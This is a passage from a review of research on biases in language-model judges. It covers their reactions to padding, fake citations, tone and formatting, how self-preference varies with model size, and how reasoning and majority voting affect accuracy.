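To allow for random changes in the verdicts, Lukassen and colleagues subtract the robustness rate (RR) from the consistency rate (CR), which is the share of verdicts that stay the same when nothing changes:

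$$\text{excess} = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated 97% of its verdicts on unchanged prompts but only 81% after padding, a drop of 16 percentage points. In the 2024 results, the drop was 11 points for Qwen2 72B and 2 for GPT-4o, so a judge with 72 billion parameters could still be quite sensitive to padding.

CALM padded only the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one, and they tested invented citations on each answer too. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of verdicts favoring an answer after they added padding or citations to it.

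| Judge | Padding, worse answer | Padding, better answer | Citation, worse answer | Citation, better answer | Emotional tone, better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 | +12 | +6 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 | −13 | −14 | −61 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −1 | −10 | −22 | −38 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 | −22 | −36 | −68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −19 | −36 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −14 | −39 | −60 |
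| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −36 | −32 | −77 |

CALM's original test, which padded the worse answer, would have made the five newer judges look almost free of length bias. They already rejected the worse answer in 94% to 98% of the unaltered pairs, so penalizing it for padding could hardly change the result. When the better answer was padded instead, all five rejected it much more often.

Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, and the prompt told the judges to ignore length, but it isn't obviously a mistake. Both answers in these pairs reach the correct result, and the better one is better only in being clearer and more coherent. Adding filler makes it less so, and a human editor might then also prefer the other answer.

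Higher-tier judges did not consistently react less to padding. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked it down somewhat more than Sonnet 5.5 did, though their margins of error overlap, and GPT-6.1 Sol marked it down the most. Qwen3.8, with only 27 billion parameters, reacted the least.

### Invented references and emotional tone

In their 2024 CALM paper, Ye and colleagues described judges that favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. Lukassen and colleagues found that most of the citations in CALM's released data belonged to other answers, so they generated new citations. GPT-3.5 Turbo still favoured answers with these citations, while GPT-4o and all five newer judges marked them down.

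The newer judges may have been right to do so, because a reader who spots an invented citation has good reason to trust the answer less. For example, one test question asks for the last step in a young bird's development, and the answer, that it leaves the nest, is supported by an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges distrust citations in general.

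An emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, it lost 55 to 77 points with the newer judges, compared with 16 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. One angry rewrite of a correct answer about the price of two cars begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which suggests that some of them did make the answer worse. Even so, tone certainly affected the newer judges' verdicts.

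### Formatting and confidence

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested formatting and confident wording in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. Gemini 2.0 Flash then added a feature, such as bold headings or the word "undoubtedly", to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked that the better answer was still better, and the researchers dropped the pairs that failed.

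The table shows the share of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The last three rows are reward models, which score each answer and are mainly used to train other models. All three have 8 billion parameters.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 28.2% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.1% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
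| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.8% | 36.2% | 42.2% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Skywork v0.2 (Llama 3.1) | 79.8% | 22.2% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 6.6% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1) | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
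| Llama 3.1 Instruct RM | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 6.3% |

The more accurate general models usually lost fewer correct verdicts, but there were large exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was as easily misled by formatting as Qwen3 8B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were equally accurate on the original pairs, but o4-mini lost nearly three times as many correct verdicts to length. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to judge, did worse than the general 7B and 8B models on every feature in the table.

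The figures for length are high partly because the test shortens the better answer as well as lengthening the worse one, and the shorter version may lose something useful. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs passed Gemini 2.5 Pro's check. The check also removes any pair that Gemini 2.5 Pro itself misjudged because of length, so judges with similar weaknesses may look more robust than they are.

Some verdicts also changed from wrong to correct. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but gained 291, a net loss of about 2 percentage points in accuracy. The net loss was 10 points for Qwen3 8B and 22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the gains may be random. Others could come from judges that mark down the added feature, which looks like good judgement here because the style features are always on the worse answer. CALM's padding test has the same limitation.

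Judges might also react to layout changes that don't make an answer more attractive. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) added blank lines, extra spaces and indentation to answers without changing the words. They also included identical copies, so the effect of layout can be compared with ordinary inconsistency. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged across four judges.

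| Benchmark | Identical copies | Changed layout | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS (dangerous requests) | 83% | 78% | 65% |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 68% | 56% | 77% |
| Persuade (student essays) | 38% | 43% | 43% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in wording. The essay results don't support this, since the judges did no better on identical copies than on reformatted ones. Formatting may have had some effect on the other two benchmarks, but each test used only about ten items, so one changed verdict can move a judge's score by 10 points.

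The cheapest of the four judges, Llama 4 Maverick, had the highest average across all tests on FORTRESS and HarmBench, and came within a point of the best on the essays. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most expensive, came last on the essays and on HarmBench. This is too little data to recommend the cheaper judge, but it gives no reason to expect a more expensive judge to be less affected by formatting.

### Why a larger judge can keep the preference

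Developers train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people favour long, polished answers, a model that learns to predict their choices will learn the same preference. There is some evidence that people have this preference. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models.

A simple model shows what this could mean for larger judges. Suppose that in the training data, quality rises by $\beta$ on average for each extra unit of length, and that people's ratings add a further $\lambda$ for the length itself. Let $r$ be the share of the remaining variation in quality that the judge can detect, from 0 to 1. To predict the ratings as well as possible, the judge should give length a weight of

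$$\lambda + (1-r)\,\beta$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a weak judge that detects a fifth of the variation should give length a weight of 0.5, while a strong judge that detects nine tenths of it should use 0.15. The weight falls because the strong judge relies less on length as a substitute for quality, which fits the drop that Yang and colleagues saw. It never falls below 0.1, the weight that people gave to length itself.

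Judge size could affect bias towards tone and polish differently from bias towards length. Any judge can detect length, but a small one may not recognise a subtly confident tone. If people reward that tone, a larger judge could learn the preference more faithfully and become more biased than the small one.

Reward models of the same size give the best evidence that training data matters. Skywork v0.2 and Skywork V2 both use Llama 3.1 8B, but V2 learned from more preference data, selected more carefully. V2 lost less than half as much to formatting as v0.2 did, and less than a third as much to a confident tone. Llama 3.1 Instruct RM was as accurate as Skywork V2 on the original pairs but lost more than twice as many verdicts to length.

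Lukassen and colleagues similarly compare three judges with 27 billion parameters. One is Qwen3.8 27B, and the other two, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of it that their makers fine-tuned to return a probability instead of text. Padding the better answer changed 10 of every 100 Qwen verdicts beyond those expected to change by chance, compared with 6 for Clef and 2 for Perplexity Decider. The fine-tuned judges also skip the written explanation, so training may not be the only cause of the difference.

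These comparisons show that a judge's preferences can change a great deal while its size stays the same, but not that a larger judge learns human preferences more faithfully. To test that, researchers would have to train judges of several sizes on the same human choices and then pad both the better and the worse answers.

The newer judges penalise padding, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea. If people reward padding and capable judges learn people's preferences faithfully, GPT-6.1 Sol should reward it too. Its makers may have used preference data that penalised padding, or other training may have outweighed people's choices. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell, because the training data are secret and only some of the models' sizes are public.

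The explanation would fail if larger judges, trained on the same choices as smaller ones, favoured padding much less than the people who made those choices. It would gain support if the larger judges' preference for padding levelled off at the human level. To test this, people would have to judge the same padded pairs as the models. Their judgments would also show whether marking down the padded answer is a bias at all.

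## Self-preference and judge size

A model that answers well should often prefer its own answers, so how often it does so is a poor measure of bias. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B compare its own answers with other models' on 500 maths problems. It chose its own answer over Llama 3.2 1B's on 73% of the problems, but over GPT-4o's on only 16%.

A judge can prefer its own answers more than half the time and still underrate them. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while three outside judges preferred Qwen's answer 54.5% of the time.

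The effect of a judge's size on self-preference depends on how researchers determine how often the judge should have chosen itself. Some larger models favour their own wrong answers more when the standard is an answer key, but larger judges favour themselves less when the standard is a panel of outside models. A third study compares how a judge treats its own poor answers with how it treats other models' poor answers. That gap grows with size, even though larger judges make fewer mistakes.

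### Choosing a wrong answer of its own

Harmful self-preference is a judge's choice of its own answer when the other answer is objectively better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues measured it on questions with an answer key, averaging over the set $G$ of seven graded models:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\frac{\text{pairs where only } g \text{ is right and the judge picks its own answer}}{\text{pairs where only } g \text{ is right}}$$

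The table shows this rate for the Qwen2.5 judges, which gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The middle column covers cases where the judge chose its own answer and exactly one answer was right.

| Judge size | Own answer chosen, MATH500 | Own answer right when chosen, MATH500 | Harmful rate, MATH500 | Harmful rate, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1.7% | 84.0% | 57.5% | 53.7% |
| 7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
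| 14B | 31.9% | 95.2% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| 32B | 51.3% | 97.7% | 71.0% | 76.0% |
| 72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% | 73.5% |

Larger judges chose their own answers more often, and on maths those choices were nearly always correct. But in the few cases where Qwen2.5 72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time.

That 86% is a plain average of seven rates, and a rate that counted every case equally would probably be lower. Five of the seven rates are 100%, but they come from weaker opponents, such as Llama 3.2 1B, which rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong, so each of those rates rests on few cases. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small.

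The rise with size is also clearest in the Qwen2.5 family. On MATH500, the Llama judges' harmful rate was 33% at 3 billion parameters and 34% to 39% at 70 billion. On MMLU, the Llama judges' rate rose from 30% to between 52% and 73%, while the Gemma 2 judges' rate stayed at about 47%.

Qwen2.5 3B, the smallest judge, chose its own answer over GPT-4o's on only 6 of the 500 maths problems. The 36% harmful rate listed for the same pairing would require at least 29 such choices, so the harmful rates must treat ties differently from the first column. In a judge this weak, a rate close to 50% looks more like guessing than self-preference.

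A strong judge could reach a high harmful rate even if authorship doesn't affect its choices. If it solves the problem again, it may repeat its mistake and accept the wrong answer whoever wrote it. The answer key shows that the judge chose wrongly, but not whether authorship affected the choice.

### Comparing the judge with outside judges

Open-ended requests have no answer key. Zhi-Yuan Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three other models instead, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They took the panel's combined verdict as the true one and calculated how much more often the judge chose itself:

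$$\text{excess over the panel} = \text{judge's self-win rate} - \text{panel's win rate for the same answers}$$

They derive this from a simple model in which the judge's choice depends on the quality gap between the answers, $\delta$, and a bonus for its own answer, $b$. The excess is the average of $\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$, where $\sigma$ turns a score difference into a probability. A judge with no bonus would have an excess of zero, however good its answers were.

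On AlpacaEval, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes with the same opponent, Llama 3.1 70B. At 0.5 billion parameters, the judge chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did. This excess was 2.1 points at 14 billion parameters and 2.6 at 32 billion. At 72 billion, the judge chose its own answers 2.2 points less often than the panel did. They conclude that larger models make less biased judges.

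The panel isn't accurate enough to settle differences of two or three points. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, though the overall win rates were close (66% from the panel, 63% from the annotators).

A bigger problem is that guessing can also produce an excess. Suppose a judge follows the panel on some pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. If the coin decides a share $c$ of the pairs, and the panel gives the judge's answers a win rate of $w$, then

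$$\text{excess over the panel} = c\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - w\right)$$

Qwen2.5 0.5B writes much worse answers than Llama 3.1 70B. If the panel preferred Qwen's answers only 8.3% of the time, a judge that chose at random would still pick them 50% of the time. Its excess would be 41.7 points, the same as the researchers measured, even though it didn't favour its own answers.

Random verdicts make the excess negative instead of positive when a judge writes better answers than its opponent. The panel gave Qwen2.5 72B a win rate of 54.5%, so deciding half the pairs by coin toss would give that judge an excess of about −2.2 points. Such errors could hide a small preference for its own answers. Every judge faced the same strong opponent, so the fall from 41.7 points may reflect better answers and fewer random verdicts as much as less self-preference.

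### Comparing its own poor answers with other models'

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add the missing control. They take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than an opponent's, and find another model whose answer is also worse than that opponent's. The judge compares each of the two worse answers with the opponent's. If it is merely bad at judging the question, it should wrongly prefer the worse answer about equally often in both comparisons.

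For question $i$, let $s_i$ be the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer, and $t_i$ the probability that it votes for the other model's. Over $n$ questions,

$$\text{corrected excess} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i - t_i\right)$$

If the judge gives its own wrong answer a 40% chance of being better and the other model's wrong answer 35%, the excess on that question is 5 points. The researchers average over both orders of each pair. Where several other models also lost, they average over all of those models.

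They reran four earlier studies this way, including those by both Chens and their colleagues, with 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows the Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval. The third column is the second minus the fourth.

| Judge size | Own worse answer chosen | Other models' worse answers chosen | Corrected excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
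| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

(The 7B row combines five opponents, while the others use only Llama 3.1 70B. Against that opponent alone, the 7B judge chose its own worse answer 35.8% of the time, with an excess of 3.3 points.)

Larger judges make fewer mistakes about all answers, but they improve much more on other models' answers than on their own. The smallest judge chooses at random, so it doesn't favor its own losing answers over other models'. The 32B judge picks its own losing answers about twice as often as another model's.

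The same thing happens on questions with an answer key. For each model family, this table gives the corrected excess, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested on these benchmarks.

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.5 | +2.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +20.0 | +19.3 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
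| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | +23.3 | +9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +1.4 | +0.9 | +8.4 |

The larger judge has the higher excess in all nine comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny and the excess doesn't always increase with size in between. On MBPP+, for instance, Qwen2.5 32B had an excess of only 0.5 points. The MATH500 result for Qwen2.5 72B is based on only 20 wrong answers. In this rerun, which uses vote probabilities, the judge chose its own wrong answer 54% of the time, while Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues reported 86%.

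### Whether the other answers are equally poor

The correction is fair only if the two losing answers are about equally bad. Both lost to the same opponent, but one may have lost by much more than the other. A 32B judge's answers probably lose by less than those of many models it is compared with, in which case even a judge with no self-preference would rate them higher.

Roytburg and colleagues checked this by comparing overall win rates, and found that the judges and the models standing in for them were usually of similar ability (a correlation of 0.85). On the three benchmarks with answer keys, they also repeated the analysis using only the two stand-ins closest to the judge in accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B's average excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, and Qwen2.5 32B's from 11.6 to 3.9, each with a standard error of about 4 points, so the 32B judge's excess might be zero. They consider their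 results robust to the choice of stand-in, but for the largest Qwen judges a good part of the excess seems to depend on it. They don't report this second check for AlpacaEval, so it can't confirm the steady rise there.

Another of their checks addressed whether a judge simply repeats its own mistake. They kept only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. A judge that solved the problem again and compared final answers would treat the two solutions alike, but Qwen2.5 72B still preferred its own by 7.9 points and Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8. Something in the wording or reasoning of the judges' own solutions must have made a difference.

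### What the summary percentages mean

The paper's abstract and introduction describe the overall result differently. According to the abstract, 51% of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6%" of the measured self-preference. According to the introduction, the judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of that self-preference, half of the experiments lose significance, and 44% show no bias or a negative one.

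The main table lists 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The corrected excess is significantly above zero in 28 of them (52%), which roughly fits both versions. It is zero or negative in 21 (39%), a little below the introduction's figure.

The 89.6% is the average percentage by which the correction lowers the rate at which judges chose their own worse answers. It matches the table if the four results on news summaries are left out. The introduction therefore describes the number correctly, and the abstract seems to apply it to the wrong group. The number does not mean that only a tenth of self-preference is real, because a judge with a negative excess counts as a drop of more than 100%, which raises the average, and the average also mixes small judges with large ones. For Qwen2.5 32B on AlpacaEval, the correction removes less than half of the original rate.

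### How the three results fit together

The excess over the panel can be split into two kinds of mistake, the wins a judge gives itself wrongly and the wins it wrongly gives away:

$$\text{excess over the panel} = (1-w)\,h - w\,u$$

$w$ is again the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, $h$ is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and $u$ is how often it rejects its own answer when that answer is better. The corrected excess is the amount by which $h$ exceeds the rate at which the judge would pick another model's worse answer.

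The next table combines the AlpacaEval figures from the two studies for the smallest Qwen2.5 judge (0.5B) and the 32B one. It is approximate, because the studies count votes differently and the 0.5B column is based on the assumption that the judge chose itself half the time.

| Per 100 comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B | 0.5B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer is worse | 92 | 40 |
| Judge picks it anyway | 46 | 9 |
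| ...as it would another model's worse answer | 46 | 4 |
| ...only because the answer is its own | 0 | 5 |
| Own answer is better, but judge rejects it | 4 | 6 |
| Excess over the panel | 42 | 3 |

The small judge gives itself 46 undeserved wins, but they come from guessing, and another model with equally weak answers would get them too. The 32B judge gives itself only 9, about 5 of them because the answers are its own. Those 5 don't show in the total because the judge also rejects six of its own better answers, which offsets them. So the excess over the panel can fall from 42 points to 3 while a judge's preference for its own text grows.

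The 32B judge is better for filtering individual answers because it makes far fewer mistakes. For a leaderboard, though, its extra 5 wins could be a bigger problem than the 0.5B judge's mistakes. If two equally good models were compared with Llama 3.1 70B, the 0.5B judge would inflate both scores by the same amount, while the 32B judge would put its own model about 5 points ahead.

On maths, larger judges chose their own wrong answers at a higher rate, while on AlpacaEval they chose their own worse answers less often. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A larger judge can often see that another model's essay is more helpful than its own, even though it wrote its own as well as it could. If it got a maths problem wrong, it is likely to lack what it needs to notice the mistake. But larger judges get fewer problems wrong, so they can still make fewer harmful choices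 in total. In Roytburg and colleagues' rerun on MATH500, Qwen2.5 3B got 71 answers wrong and chose its own in 48% of those cases, making about 34 harmful choices. Qwen2.5 72B got 20 wrong and made about 11 harmful choices.

This account is plausible, but its weakest part is the claim that larger judges' preference is more specific to their own text. That claim depends on how well the stand-in answers match the judge's own in quality, and the evidence comes almost entirely from models released in 2024 or earlier.

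### Recognising its own text

One proposed cause is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. According to the summary of their results in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. If recognition improves with size, this could explain why larger judges have a higher corrected excess.

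Roytburg and colleagues' rerun of the summary test doesn't support that explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were the judges, and GPT-5 decided which summary was better. When a judge's own summary was worse, the judge still chose it 47% to 50% of the time. The judges chose other models' worse summaries even more often, so the corrected excess was between −18 and −23 points.

This is weaker evidence against self-recognition than it seems. The judges chose the other models' supposedly worse summaries 67% to 70% of the time, so they must have disagreed with GPT-5 about which summaries were good. GPT-4's stand-ins, which included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, were also newer models and may have written better summaries than GPT-4, in which case a fair judge would have preferred them too.

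Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare its news summaries with GPT-3.5's and found a direction in its internal activations that separated verdicts biased toward its own summaries from unbiased ones. Pushing the activations along that direction changed 97% of the verdicts in which the judge had wrongly chosen its own summary. But with the simpler of their two methods, it also changed 87% to 93% of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly chosen its own, and only 20% to 23% of those in which it had rightly chosen GPT-3.5's. One would expect the same results from a direction that means "choose the other model's summary", whether or not the judge is biased, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has a separate representation of itself.

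### Familiar text and shared style

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it, just because the text is familiar. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gave to token $k$ after reading the tokens before it. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, since it tends to pick tokens that it considers likely. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not they had written it themselves.

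Familiarity would also explain the corrected excess. If a judge and another model reach the same wrong answer, the judge's own solution will still usually be more familiar to it. To separate familiarity from recognition, researchers would have to match the two answers for perplexity as well as quality and see whether the judge still preferred its own. Repeating this with judges of several sizes would show whether familiarity explains the rise.

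Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same attractive or humorous style. They then measured the excess over the panel again, leaving DeepSeek-V3 out of the panel.

| Judge | New style | Excess before | Excess after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
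| Qwen2.5 7B | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The excess fell in every case but never disappeared, so the researchers suggest that content also contributes. The smaller judges started with a larger excess, and the two Llama judges' excess fell by similar proportions, about 60%.

Rewriting could also produce this result by improving the answers, not only by removing a familiar style. If one capable model rewrites both answers, the weaker one may improve more, bringing the panel's win rate closer to 50%. By the coin-toss formula above, that would lower the excess of a small, partly random judge even if style had no effect on the judge. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues checked that the rewriting had changed the meaning very little, but an answer can keep its meaning and still become clearer or more useful.

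Their training experiment also supports this. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, which should make the two models' answers and preferences more alike. The excess fell from 10.5 points to 2.1 for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The developers' own chat versions, trained on different data, had excesses of 6.1 and 7.6 points, respectively. Self-preference can therefore change severalfold while a model's size stays the same.

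They also found that Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version each attended more to its own answers than the other version did. This result is consistent with both recognition and familiarity, and it doesn't show that the extra attention caused the preference.

### Answers from related models

If familiarity or shared training data causes self-preference, a judge should also favour other models from its family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) separate the two preferences in *Play Favorites*. They use human ratings to measure quality, then estimate how many points a judge adds to its own answers and how many it adds to answers from other models in its family. Their results suggest that judges do favour other models in their family, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

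In November 2026, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, adapted the method to compare two types of model. Most language models write one token after another, while diffusion models fill in many tokens at once and refine them. Six judges, three of each type, answered 150 prompts and rated everyone's answers from 1 to 10. For each judge, the researchers fitted

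$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{other judges' average} + \gamma\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{other model of the same type}] + \text{error}$$

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the bonus for the judge's own answers, and $\lambda$ the bonus for other models of its type.

The bonus judges gave their own answers was positive for five of the six judges and statistically significant for four, with an average of 0.38 points. These models date from 2025 and 2026, so signs of self-preference aren't limited to the older judges in the other studies. The bonus was largest for Gemma 4 26B, at 0.82, and close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemma 4 26B and its diffusion version are the smallest models in the panel whose size is public, so size alone doesn't determine how the judges rank by bonus.

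The judges didn't generally favour their own type. The average effect across all six was −0.07 points, which was not significant. DiffusionGemma marked the other diffusion models down by 0.46 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the other token-by-token models down by 0.21.

These results don't settle whether judges favour their own family, because type and family overlap in the panel. Google made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B, so its closest relative in the panel is a model of the other type. If DiffusionGemma favoured Gemma 4's answers, its scores for the other diffusion models would look low by comparison. Casu and colleagues didn't include a separate family term because the panel's diffusion models come from three different families and too few such models exist.

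Using the other judges' average as the measure of quality can also make a difference in taste look like self-preference. A model that favors short, direct answers will tend to write them and rate them highly. If the other five judges favor more detail, the model will seem to prefer its own answers, even if it would give the same mark to a short answer from any other model.

Roytburg and colleagues' data suggest that any family effect was small for their older judges. Some of their stand-in answers came from the judge's own family. Leaving those answers out hardly changed the results, though it would have raised the corrected excess if judges had favoured them as much as their own.

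### Grading with a rubric

Lin found no sign that judges favored answers from their own model family when grading exam answers with a rubric. For most questions, the rubric included the official answer. The table shows the average mark each family of judges gave to each family's answers.

| Judge | GPT-5.6 Luna's answers | Claude Sonnet 5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.4% | 88.6% |
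| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 86.4% |

Lin describes each family as slightly kinder to the other's answers. In absolute scores, this is true only of Luna, since Sonnet 5 gave its own answers 0.3 points more than Luna's. But it holds in relative terms, because Luna's judges put Sonnet 5 further ahead than Sonnet 5's own judges did. The differences are too small to matter either way.

An official answer should make self-preference less likely, since a judge can see that its own wrong answer doesn't match. However, Lin's averages include many answers that any judge should have marked highly, while the studies of harmful self-preference cover only cases where the judge's own answer was worse. A preference limited to those cases could be hard to see in an average close to 90%. With only one model from each family, Lin also can't distinguish a judge's preference for its family from a preference for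 itself.

A rubric may not prevent self-preference on every task. Casu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of rubric-based grading by Pombal, Rei and Martins, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured its own answers to programming questions but marked its own medical answers down. Both results come from the same model, so neither its size nor its general ability can explain the difference.

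## What improves a judge besides making it larger

Developers can improve a judge without changing its size by having it reason before it gives a verdict, combining the verdicts of several judges, or prompting or training it to resist particular biases. Each method corrects only some errors, so developers need to know why a judge fails before choosing a remedy.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Qwen2.5 72B was giving its verdicts without any reasoning when it chose its own wrong maths answers 86% of the time. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues didn't test that judge with reasoning, but they tested five others, from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge gave its verdict first without reasoning and then after writing a short analysis. To test long reasoning, they used versions of the same models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. The table shows the five judges'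 average harmful rate, which is the share of cases in which a judge picked its own wrong answer over a right one.

| Benchmark | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |
| MMLU (facts) | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |

Reasoning helped least on MMLU, probably because a judge can redo a calculation but can't usually work out a fact it doesn't know. The effect also varied between judges. On maths, short reasoning cut the rate from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5 32B. Short reasoning used roughly 100 to 240 tokens per maths verdict, compared with about 800 to 1,500 for long reasoning.

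The long-reasoning column doesn't give a fair comparison, because the DeepSeek versions wrote their own answers and so made different mistakes. The short-reasoning column doesn't have this problem. But a judge can also lower its harmful rate by declaring a tie, and the researchers don't report how often the judges picked the right answer after reasoning.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-reasoning test with their control, which subtracts how often the judge picks another model's wrong answer. They found only limited evidence that reasoning reduced the remaining bias. The two results are compatible. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 40% of the time, and reasoning lowers these rates to 30% and 20%. The harmful rate would fall by 20 points, but the judge would still favour its own answers by 10 points, so reasoning would have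 made it better at spotting mistakes but no fairer to other models.

*AgentJudgeBench* found that reasoning improved judges' grading of software agents' plans by at most 0.3 points. More reasoning can't reveal which of several good plans the scoring program counts as correct. The benchmark's measure also averages over every plan, good or bad, while the harmful rate covers only cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong. If those cases make up 4% of all comparisons, a fall in the harmful rate from 71% to 56% changes only 0.6% of the verdicts.

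Reasoning can also strengthen one bias while it weakens another. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested five judges on padded answers, also tested them when they wrote a step-by-step analysis first. Their bias towards formatted text fell. The share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the same content in plain prose dropped from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But four of the five judges became more favourable to padded answers. GPT-4o, which had been almost neutral at −0.04, moved to +0.26. Listing each answer's points may give a judge more reasons to credit the longer answer, though Soumik didn't test this explanation.

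### Why repeated votes add so little

If three judges each have a chance $p$ of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five judges, it is right 83.7% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785. Voting lowers accuracy when the judges are wrong more often than right. Qwen3 1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar's misleading pairs, so a majority of three independent votes at that rate would be right 44.5% of the time, and a majority of five 43.1%.

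Five repeated votes raised the judge's accuracy slightly, to 48.2%. The gain is about eight of the 419 pairs, which is within the margin of error for a single vote. Voting made little difference because the votes were nearly always the same.

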